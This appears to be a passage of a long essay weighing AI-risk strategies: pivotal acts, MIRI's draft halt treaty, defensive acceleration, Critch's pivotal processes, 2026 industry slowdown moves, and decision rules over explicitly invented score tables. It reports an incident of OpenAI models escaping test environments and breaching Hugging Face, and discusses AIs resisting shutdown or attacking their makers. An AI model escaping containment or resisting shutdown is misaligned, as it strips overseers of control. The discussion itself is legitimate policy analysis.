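Another objection is that the plan would not make alignment much easier, because an AI strong enough for the task would be nearly as hard to align as any other superintelligence. One LessWrong commenter considered what would follow if an AI team destroyed the world's specialised AI chips. Every government would treat the team as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories. The team would need an AI that could hold off the world's armies and keep society running, and the commenter doubted that such an AI would be much easier to align than one with no limits on its task.

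Yudkowsky compares the AI to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless its design actively prevents it. He argues that some tasks are less dangerous than others, so developers should look for the least dangerous one that is still powerful enough. He usually gives the example of destroying all the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train AI, but only to indicate the scale. He told Ngo that he had a different act in mind, which would be easier to align an AI to perform but was also politically unacceptable. He did not describe it, so nobody else can check whether it is easier.

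Ngo suggested a task that sounds much gentler, having an AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than a difficult engineering job because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He expected the first workable solution, if anyone found one, to consist almost entirely of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it didn't need.

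Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether abilities can be separated. Ngo thought developers might build an AI that understands the world much better than people do but is less inclined to pursue goals in it, and that such an AI could help with alignment before anyone built a dangerous one. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can build a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones, because the two skills have too much in common. Developers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to. He thought the skills needed for scientific reasoning and for taking over the world overlap in the same way, and that people underestimate this because they don't know what the skills have in common.

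Yudkowsky and Ngo both cited GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Yudkowsky pointed out that one fairly simple design had acquired a wide range of skills, which was evidence against the expectation that each skill would need its own training. Ngo pointed out that it could do a good deal of reasoning without behaving much like an agent. Both descriptions were accurate, but GPT-3's behaviour didn't settle what a far more capable AI would be like.

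By 2022 Yudkowsky had come close to conceding the objection. In *AGI Ruin* he considers two ways to align a powerful AI. Developers could give it exactly the values that humanity would hold on reflection, which he thinks are far too complicated for a first attempt. Or they could make it *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off even if it doesn't fully share their values. He thinks corrigibility is less hopeless but still expects it to fail, because an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. MIRI had tried and failed to describe mathematically an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself. By his own account, the world needed a pivotal act, but no one was on course to build an AI that could safely perform it.

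### From an AI's act to a worldwide halt

In the 2021 debate Yudkowsky said that if stopping the danger didn't require superintelligence, "we could go do that thing right now". As far as he could tell, people had no such option. Around the same time, an anonymous questioner suggested that he was describing a failure of coordination. He answered that he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing, but that Earth would never do the same. *AGI Ruin* left the possibility slightly open. He wrote that if all the powerful developers held back, they would only delay the disaster, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

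Within a year, Yudkowsky was publicly calling for something very close to that. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), written for *TIME*, he asked for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. He also wanted the large computer clusters shut down, and said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Governments would now carry out the task he had previously given to a superintelligent machine. They would not need to align an AI first, but they would face the political obstacle that he had treated as hopeless.

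Yudkowsky and Soares conclude in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that advanced AI development should halt. In their online *Resources for Chapter 13*, they call a long global ban "the only real path forward". They reject a single international project to build superintelligence carefully because they think nobody yet knows how to do it. They do want people to build smarter-than-human AI eventually. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, they say they would first invest in making adult humans more intelligent, though they don't ask supporters of a ban to agree with that. The idea serves the same purpose as the simulated researchers, which is to give more capable people time to solve the problem.

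Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turned the demand into a draft treaty for MIRI. Later countries could join, but it would start with the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), its main provisions would work as follows:

- **Training.** The draft measures the size of a training run by the number of calculations it takes. Developers would have to report runs above 10²² calculations and get approval for them, and could carry out none above 10²⁴. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵, so the ban would begin at less than a tenth of its training.
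- **Chips.** Owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them into monitored facilities. In 2025 that many chips cost roughly half a million dollars.
- **Research.** Governments would restrict work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because such advances would let people build dangerous AI with less computing power.
- **Enforcement.** Members could impose sanctions on anyone trying to build superintelligence, and in the last resort could use limited cyber or military force.

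Narrow uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. A joint technical body would inspect facilities and update the limits, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

Yudkowsky defended the same policy in April 2026, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argues that a ban has to work everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as deadly to people in other countries as one built next door. Only states acting under law could enforce such a ban predictably, so that people know the rules and can avoid the penalties. He rules out violence by individuals on practical grounds as well. If somebody attacked one company, the others would carry on, and the cause would lose public sympathy.

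### Whether a screen would reject a halt

A worldwide halt is decisive by any ordinary standard, and Abecassis describes what MIRI wants as "an immediate and decisive halt" to advances in general AI. But as with any delay, whether it counts as a pivotal act depends on how people use the time.

The halt is also vulnerable to a screen, as other decisive plans are, because its success depends on one uncertain condition. By Yudkowsky's own reasoning, a ban that works in only most countries fails. It could also do harm if cautious developers stopped and reckless ones carried on elsewhere. Enforcement would be dangerous too, because he would have the great powers threaten to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons even if it belonged to nuclear-armed North Korea. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but a screen would have to include a future in which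 it did.

The scores below, again made up, compare a halt with the gradual plan from the earlier example.

| Future | Halt | Gradual plan | Regret of halt | Regret of gradual plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment easy, halt holds | 60 | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Alignment easy, halt breaks down | 50 | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Hard world, halt holds | 80 | 5 | 0 | 75 |
| Hard world, halt breaks down | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

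Both plans fail a screen that requires a score of at least 50 in every future. The halt's worst regret is 40, against 75 for the other plan. The plan to install monitoring devices had a worst regret of 90, mainly because a flaw in the devices could put somebody permanently in control. An unnecessary halt would mean losing years of medical and economic progress, but governments could end it. MIRI's draft provides for a review every three years and lets a country leave after twelve months' notice.

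This advantage depends on how badly a halt might break down. Suppose that in the future where alignment is easy, the halt collapses and leads to a major war, so it scores 10 instead of 50. Its worst regret rises to 80, which is higher than the gradual plan's. A serious analysis would therefore have to study the ways a treaty could fail as carefully as the dangers of AI.

MIRI's case for strict limits is close to an argument from robustness. Yudkowsky and Soares reject waiting to see what happens because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. A low limit on training protects people as long as the danger begins above it, so it can work even if a limit based on the best guess would be too high. They are willing to give up some of AI's benefits for that protection, much as a water agency pays for storage it may never need.

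MIRI imagines governments moving toward the halt gradually rather than adopting the draft straight away. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack vital infrastructure, then track their chips, notify each other of large training runs, and test ways to verify limits before agreeing on any. These steps would take time, yet the argument for a decisive act began with the claim that gradual measures would come too late. MIRI replies that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears, and that an alarming near miss or a surge of public support could lead governments to act quickly.

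## The case for fast defence and shared action

Many people accept that advanced AI could kill everyone and that one careful developer can't stop a careless one, but don't want anyone to destroy the world's AI chips by force. Some want to make the world much harder to attack before dangerous AI arrives. Others want a change as large as a pivotal act, but carried out jointly by many governments and companies. Both plans are ambitious, so Yudkowsky's complaint about safe but useless ideas isn't enough to reject them.

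### Defences that work against many attackers

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is the best-known advocate of the defensive approach. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, dates his first essay on it, "My techno-optimism", to November 2023. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) gives the approach's full name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants technology to advance, but he wants people to focus on technologies that help them defend themselves rather than do harm. He worries most about superintelligent AI, which he thinks could destroy humanity or permanently take away its power if people build it wrongly.

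Defence suits deep uncertainty because defenders don't have to know who will attack. Repairing a flaw in a web browser keeps out a criminal, a hostile army or an escaped AI, and better ventilation slows a virus whether it came from a market or a laboratory. Inspecting large training runs, by comparison, helps only if the danger comes from a run the inspectors know about. Defences do some good in almost every future, and that is much of what robustness screening tests for.

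Defenders have to act faster than attackers, because a repair does little good if it reaches a hospital's computers a week after the attackers do. Buterin doesn't rely on defenders getting there first. Coinlive reports that his 2025 essay also proposed holding the users, deployers and developers of AI responsible for it, and building a worldwide "soft pause" mechanism into industrial computing hardware.

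It is unclear whether defenders can keep up with an AI that is smarter than they are. One reason for optimism is that an advantage in attack seldom lasts between states, because states copy their rivals' new weapons. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* explains why pessimists think this may not carry over to AI. People on both sides of a war need air, but an AI doesn't. If it made the atmosphere unbreathable, people would have to spend enormous amounts on sealed environments, while the AI would have nothing comparable to protect.

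The law may hold defenders back too. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* considers using an obedient AI to stop a hostile one. The people who control the obedient AI may not be able to act in time without breaking the law, and if they break it they may face a public backlash. But the article also suggests that defenders might meet weak attackers before strong ones and learn from them. An AI that expects its makers to shut it down has little to lose by attacking, so it may try before it is strong enough to have a good chance of winning.

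### Giving defenders the best models first

Two AI companies tried a version of this approach in computer security in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company instead gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million worth of free use. Anthropic expected similar models to spread before long, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to repair the most important software first.

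By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand severe flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, but outsiders checked some of the figures. Reviewers, most of them from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 flaws that the newer model had rated as severe in open-source software. They judged 91 per cent of the flaws to be real and 62 per cent to be severe, so the model overrated real flaws more often than it reported false ones.

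OpenAI began a similar effort within weeks. On 7 May it gave a limited group access to a security model, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), and a few days later it launched a wider programme called Daybreak. Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) treats the programme as a direct competitor to Anthropic's. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI offered three levels of access from the start: a standard model for general work, a version for security staff doing defensive work, and the specialised model for a few tasks under controlled conditions. More than 30 open-source projects, including Python and cURL, joined an OpenAI scheme to fix reported flaws, according to ITPro. In August OpenAI added a higher tier with a more advanced model, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more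 powerful cybersecurity model*. In November it introduced a successor in *GPT‑6 Cyber* and said it had trained the new model to stay within the limits that researchers set.

The most persuasive results come from public agencies. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of a widely used make of network router. The manufacturer issued repairs, and the Polish team confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed. This is good evidence that the tools can help against real attackers, though in this case the attackers had found flaws first. A European Union review of 27 software projects used models from several companies. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them.

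Press accounts of GPT-6 Cyber are harder to interpret. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays two. In one, the model wrote working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, and the owners have patched them all. In the other, patches were prepared for 948 "potential issues". A potential issue may turn out to be harmless, so the number alone doesn't show how much safer Linux has become.

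Critics say the restricted releases give defenders less than they seem to. A consultancy's review, SoftwareReviews' *Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, calls Anthropic's project a head start, not a "permanent moat", and points out that Anthropic itself expects the capability to spread. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak's tier for defenders leave them worse off than attackers, who can download open models and strip out the safeguards. Defenders who depend on one supplier can also lose their tools through no fault of their own. Anthropic reported that a 2026 US government export control directive suspended all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The models were still unavailable when OpenAI expanded Daybreak, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners*.

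### Where speed adds risk

AI now finds flaws faster than people can repair them. By late May, open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had repaired 75 of the roughly 530 severe flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. The figure was likely to improve, since it was still early in the 90 days Anthropic allows for repairs. But Anthropic also estimated that the flaws its model had already found in open-source code would include nearly 3,900 severe ones. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. To repair 3,900 flaws in that time, maintainers would have to fix 325 to 650 a month, and users would then have to install the repairs.

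Finding a flaw quickly can temporarily increase the risk of attack. A report may leak before a patch exists, and once the patch is public, attackers can study it to learn how to break into machines that don't yet have it. Anthropic acknowledges that the present period, in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly, brings new risks. But businesses patching their own code used a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, so defenders with staff to spare gain far more from faster discovery than volunteers do.

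Wider access creates a second problem. Most software stays undefended for longer if vetting is slow, but rushing it may give attackers the tools. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. In June it was extending access from about 50 organisations to about 200, and it said no company it knew of had safeguards good enough for a general release. In October it began letting security professionals apply for access at three levels.

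The defensive tools can also be dangerous themselves. During the summer, OpenAI models escaped from the company's closed test environments and broke into part of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI later included a simulation of the incident in the training of GPT-6 Cyber. If AI agents do the defending, the defence could fail in the futures where people most need it, those where AI doesn't stay under control.

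"Fast defence" here means the gradual plan with a rapid defensive programme added. The scores below, which are made up like the earlier ones, show how it might do in a screen.

| Future | Fast defence | Gradual plan | Regret of fast defence | Regret of gradual plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment easy, defences arrive first | 95 | 90 | 0 | 5 |
| Alignment easy, defences arrive late | 80 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
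| Hard world, defences arrive first | 45 | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Hard world, defences arrive late | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Fast defence does well if the screen compares regrets, because its worst regret is 10, compared with 40 for the gradual plan alone. Even when the defences come late, the damage is limited to problems such as half-repaired flaws that attackers have learned about. But fast defence fails a screen that requires a score of at least 50 in every future, because in a hard world good defences give people more time but don't make anybody's AI safe. Its low regret also depends on which other options the analyst considers. If these include a worldwide halt that would hold and score 80 in a hard world, the regret of fast defence in that world rises to 35 if the defences come first and 75 if they come late.

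People can pursue both defence and a halt, since repairing software doesn't prevent anyone from negotiating a treaty. This makes fast defence easy to recommend as part of a strategy, though it's much harder to justify as the whole strategy.

### Why Critch objects to planning a forcible act

Andrew Critch is mostly concerned with what happens in the years before anyone could carry out a forcible act. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he accepts that AI could cause human extinction and that one safe project wouldn't stop the others, but he doesn't think it follows that the first group to build a safe AI should use it to destroy everyone else's hardware.

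He asks readers to imagine an organisation that plans to do this. It has to hire people who will tolerate hostility to the rest of the world, so other institutions won't want to work with it. As it grows, its staff know each other less well and begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or prepare a defence, which makes rash decisions more likely.

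Competitors will react as well. Staff who change jobs will carry news of the plan, and people at other companies will fear for their property and perhaps their lives. If they believe the winner will take control of everything, they have a reason to race and cut corners on safety. All this can happen even if the organisation never builds an AI capable of the act.

Critch does want humanity to have emergency shutdown tools, such as non-nuclear devices that disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse, for use against an AI that has escaped onto the internet or a country that is developing AI unsafely. But he objects to AI companies planning to build these tools themselves. He argues that before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help with regulation,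 so the company doesn't have to do everything itself at the last minute.

One reader questioned the premise that other projects must stop. A safe AI in the lead might protect people with defences such as vaccines, deter other AIs from attacking, and help everyone reach agreements. But the reader also noted that safety takes time and money, so a less cautious project might overtake the safe one. Fast defence has the same weakness if its builders also have to stay ahead in AI.

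### A change that many institutions bring about

Critch's second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), describes how he would achieve a large change without relying on a single actor. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed and built the emitters and installed them in their own territories.

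He thinks the shared route is safer because it can happen piece by piece. He also thinks it should be more practical, since nobody needs to fear that one group is about to remake the world, and no laboratory has to recruit people willing to do that. He doesn't claim that humanity will succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening than burning all the world's GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. In his own GPU example, he had been deliberately blunt about how alarming such a plan would be.

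Other readers raised technical doubts. Engineers can make a simple device with fixed software very hard to hack, but a system that recognises rogue AI has to take in a lot of information and receive regular updates, and both give an attacker a way in. It will also sometimes raise a false alarm, and one reader asked what an American system would do if it flagged an AI in China as rogue.

These criticisms matter for a screen because sharing the work changes how a system is built but not necessarily how it behaves once finished. A network of emitters that ten countries built together could contain the same flaw as one company's monitoring devices. Sharing the work gives more people a chance to notice the flaw, and they can stop after the first few installations. An analyst would therefore have to score the building stage and the finished system separately.

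### The claim that one actor is more likely to succeed

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without comparing them with the problems of acting together. His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. People know what a plague looks like, researchers had demonstrated alarming results, and there was no huge commercial incentive to continue, yet the world hadn't banned it. He asked why demonstrations of AI should do any better. He thought aiming to act alone raised the chance of carrying out a pivotal act by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for how others would react to the plan.

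Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act without considering what led up to it. An organisation building what it needs for an invasive act would frighten other laboratories and institutions for years beforehand.

The choice between the two positions depends on how likely humanity is to survive without the act. Suppose a group has a 10 per cent chance of getting to the point of acting, and half of all such acts end in disaster. If humanity otherwise has a 1 per cent chance of surviving, the attempt raises that to about 6 per cent. If humanity otherwise has a 60 per cent chance, the attempt lowers it to 59 per cent, before counting any of the harm Critch describes. If racing and fear take ten percentage points off the chance of survival in cases where the group never gets to act, the 59 per cent falls to 50 per cent. Wentworth's argument is therefore strong only if humanity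 is otherwise unlikely to survive, and the chance of carrying out the act isn't enough to decide between the two positions.

Yudkowsky had the same doubt. He thought it obviously impossible for humanity to develop the emergency tools Critch wanted, and challenged him to do it, or at least to get gain-of-function research banned first, which should be far easier. Another reader objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. In Critch's favour, a state has more reason to fear an AI that could overthrow it than a risky virus experiment, so the failure to ban such experiments is only weak evidence that states would fail to act on AI. But Wentworth and Yudkowsky were right to ask who would take the first step, and for several years nobody had a good answer.

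### The attempts to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to use them yet. A screen based on regret would favour this request, because little would be lost by developing the tools if they turned out not to be needed.

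In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on developers to improve AI more slowly so that safety work could keep up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes his three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits, and governments would seek international coordination, especially with China. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other.

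Endorsing it committed them to little. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators and urged other developers to do the same. Evaluators might catch carelessness, but they don't limit how fast a careful company may develop AI.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that laboratories first agree on how to measure progress. He proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores for better predictions. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures as 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. Laboratories would promise not to go below an agreed score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But Pachocki did not name a first threshold, and new reasoning methods can improve a model's abilities without changing its score. Laboratories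 also calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

On 30 November Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on the choices people make, and announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay, that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January, and that smaller research continued in the meantime. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

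Hours later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improved. UA.News points out that they did not say what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. OpenAI had also asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, because competitors who agree to produce less can look like a cartel.

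Not everyone was slowing down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a scornful account of Amodei's proposal, says that Google had released four of its most advanced models since the middle of October. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, denied that the industry needed to slow down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic, which tries to stay at the front so that others will copy its safety practices, also gives them a reason to race by racing itself.

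These events support part of what Critch expected. AI companies demonstrated alarming abilities before AGI, and the people who saw them, including many inside the companies, began to support common rules without anyone having to threaten a rival's hardware. But Wentworth's doubt still stands, because after five months of letters and essays the most definite result was a six-week delay by one company. Amodei called even that delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American laboratories are seldom more than a few months apart. He now says that only law can make every company comply, since a single one that refuses could endanger the public.

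The law he wants includes a measure well suited to deep uncertainty. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model much more capable than its predecessors to develop the next ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. If companies take a year to build each new generation of AI, the rule would barely slow them. If AI begins to build its successors in weeks, a 90-day wait would limit it to about four generations a year. The rule therefore matters most if progress is dangerously fast, and an analyst doesn't need to predict whether it will be. Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, which would still allow about 26 generations a year.

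The rule's success depends on the agency that enforces it. Companies might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none large enough to count as a much more capable model, so the agency would have to add them up. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a company that makes AI videos, thinks the regulator is the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who could shut it off. A screen should include a future in which those officials protect the largest companies or use their power against political opponents. This possibility would count against the plan, though less heavily than a flaw in devices that one group controls permanently, because a legislature can repeal a law.

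## Whether the veto depends on the rule the screen applies

A screen can apply several rules to the same scores, and the rules often give different results. The example below is invented, like the earlier ones, but has five futures and three plans. The gradual plan again consists of standards, inspections and treaties, and it is the default if nobody chooses another plan. The decisive act stops every dangerous AI project at once. Staged defence spreads protective measures quickly and prepares stronger ones in case people need them.

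| Future | Gradual plan | Decisive act | Staged defence | Regret of gradual plan | Regret of decisive act | Regret of staged defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment easy, countries cooperate | 90 | 40 | 75 | 0 | 50 | 15 |
| Alignment easy, countries are rivals | 70 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Alignment moderately hard | 60 | 45 | 60 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Hard world, decisive act works | 0 | 80 | 35 | 80 | 0 | 45 |
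| Hard world, decisive act backfires | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

In the first three futures, the decisive act leaves people alive but worse off than they needed to be, because it halts useful work and makes enemies. The two hard worlds differ in other ways besides whether the act works, so the other plans score differently in each.

### Enough successes, least regret, or a floor

Suppose the screen accepts any plan that scores at least 50 in most of the five futures. The gradual plan and staged defence each do so in three, so both pass. The decisive act reaches 50 in only one, so the screen vetoes it.

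This rule doesn't choose between the two plans that pass. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating a satisficing threshold as a minimum requirement and choosing among the plans that meet it on other grounds, which might include dropping a plan if another does at least as well in every future and better in some. They contrast this with the philosopher Michael Slote's view that it can be rational to choose a good-enough option even when a better one is just as easy to get. On Slote's view, someone selling a house may accept a good price while knowing they could get a higher one with no more effort.

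They also distinguish it from the economist Herbert Simon's original idea of satisficing, in which people look at options one at a time and stop at the first that is good enough. An analyst who worked that way might test the gradual plan, see it pass and never consider staged defence.

The veto on the decisive act also depends heavily on the threshold. If 45 counts as good enough, the act passes in three futures, which is enough to pass the screen. At 40 it passes in four, more than either of the other plans. A score of 45 stands for a poorer and more hostile world in which people are still alive. Two people could agree on every score in the table and still disagree about the veto, because they disagree about whether such a world is good enough. Someone who expects extinction by default, as Yudkowsky does, has reason to say it is, while someone who expects alignment to be easy would see it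 as a great deal of needless damage.

Another rule, *minimax regret*, chooses the plan whose worst regret is smallest. The worst regret is 45 for staged defence, 50 for the decisive act and 80 for the gradual plan, so the rule chooses staged defence, or the decisive act if staged defence isn't available. In the second case, this cautious-sounding rule selects the boldest plan because it counts failing to prevent a disaster as heavily as causing one.

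Supporters of decisive action might therefore welcome minimax regret, but only if there is no reasonable intermediate plan. In this example, staged defence is never outstanding, but it wins under minimax regret because it avoids both the gradual plan's failure in the hard world where the act would work and most of the harm the act would do in the easy worlds.

A *floor* rejects any plan that scores below a fixed minimum in even one future. With a floor of 10, the decisive act fails because it scores 0 where it backfires, and the gradual plan fails because it scores 0 in the hard world where the act would work. Staged defence passes because its lowest score is 20. If the analyst raises the floor to 25, all three plans fail.

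### When every plan fails

Suppose again that staged defence isn't available. Both remaining plans now fail to meet the floor of 10, but the world has to follow one of them. If officials carry on as before, they have adopted the gradual plan, even though it failed the same test.

A floor therefore favours inaction only if the default course is exempt from it. This exemption can arise without anyone deciding on it, because an agency that screens only submitted proposals will test the decisive act but not the course already under way.

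In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found the same problem in environmental law. He examined the idea that governments should guard against possible harm before anyone has proved it. In the strong form he criticised, a government must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. A 1998 meeting of scientists, officials and campaigners at Wingspread, Wisconsin, added that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. Sunstein objected that such a rule gives no guidance at all, because it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", whereas many people thought it was too strict.

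In each of his examples, the precautionary principle counts against both the regulation and its absence. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from harmful drugs, but patients who need a good one may die waiting for it. A ban on nuclear power removes the risk of a reactor accident but may lead a country to burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water can make public supplies so expensive that people dig private wells, where the water may contain more arsenic.

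Sunstein then asked why so many people believe the principle tells them what to do. Part of his answer is that people dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size. They notice what might get worse if they change something and overlook the benefits they give up by leaving it alone. Exempting the default from the screen has the same effect on how people read the table. The decisive act and the gradual plan each score 0 in a different hard world, but the 0 looks like harm somebody has done when the decisive act backfires and like bad luck when the gradual plan fails.

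Sunstein considered several replies, including that officials tend to neglect distant dangers and people are too optimistic, so a principle biased towards caution may correct the balance. He accepted that it sometimes does, but pointed out that health or the environment is often at stake on both sides. One could similarly defend exempting the default from the screen on the grounds that people who propose bold plans tend to overrate them. That is a good reason to be sceptical of the scores they give their own plans, but not to leave the gradual plan unscored.

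Another reply is to fall back on a weaker principle, under which governments may act without certainty and should take cheap precautions. Sunstein did not object to this, and thought it sensible to weigh the risks on each side and give special attention to unlikely catastrophes. But this weaker principle no longer produces an automatic veto.

He has also written about *maximin*, the rule that chooses the plan with the best worst case. It closely resembles the floor, but it ranks plans instead of setting a fixed minimum. In *Laws of Fear*, he calls it appealing when nobody can assign probabilities, especially when the outcomes are extremely bad. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) judged it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general because it is likely to make people worse off, but attractive under four conditions, one of which is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

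The article *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* considers hazards whose probabilities nobody can state, possibly including those of AI. It warns against eliminating the worst case if doing so imposes high risks and costs, gives up large benefits or creates new uncertain risks. A decisive act against AI could easily do all of these. The warning applies equally to vetoing the act, because a veto removes the danger that the act backfires but leaves the danger that the gradual plan fails.

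In the two-plan case, the plans tie under maximin because each has a worst score of 0. If the analyst breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst scores, the decisive act wins by 40 to 10. It also wins on regret. But the gradual plan wins if the analyst counts the futures in which each plan scores at least 50. When every plan fails the floor, the choice depends on the fallback rule, so people should agree on that rule before they see the scores.

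### Giving one assumption a veto

Mogensen and Thorstad reach a similar conclusion from decision theory. They picture a person's uncertainty as a committee. Each member holds one complete set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out, and recommends the plan with the best average result under those probabilities.

The rule philosophers call Liberal permits a plan if at least one member thinks it is the best. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that in Robalino and Lempert's climate study, this rule would probably permit the carbon tax, the technology subsidy or the two combined, since each is best under some reasonable set of probabilities. One member's support is enough to permit a plan, even if all the others think it disastrous.

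The opposite rule, called Conservative, permits a plan only if every member thinks it is the best. In the climate study it would presumably permit no policy, because somebody on the committee would always object. Mogensen and Thorstad think both rules give individual members too much power.

They make a related complaint about rules based only on the extremes. One ranks plans by the average result the most pessimistic member expects. Another combines that figure with the most optimistic member's. Suppose two tax policies do about equally well when markets work smoothly and equally badly when they fail often, but one does much better when markets fail moderately. Most people would prefer that policy, yet these rules may rate the two the same.

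A floor is less demanding than the Conservative rule, since a plan only has to be good enough in every future and needn't be the best in any. Staged defence passes the floor of 10 although the gradual plan beats it in both easy worlds. But serious studies use many more than five futures, and any given plan for AI may well end in disaster in at least one future out of a thousand or more. If a single failure is enough for a veto, making the analysis more thorough by adding futures can only make the screen stricter.

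A floor is still a reasonable response to permanent catastrophe, which is the reason for wanting a veto. Its weakness is that it treats a plan that fails in one strange case in the ensemble the same as a plan that fails in half of them. Dalrymple's deployment rule shares this weakness, because a breach under one starting condition is enough to keep an AI system out of use.

### How an extra plan can change the verdict

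Regret compares a plan with the best one available, so adding a plan to the list can change the regret of the others. Suppose the screen accepts any plan whose worst regret is 50 or less. With the three plans in the table, the decisive act just passes, staged defence passes with 45, and the gradual plan fails with 80.

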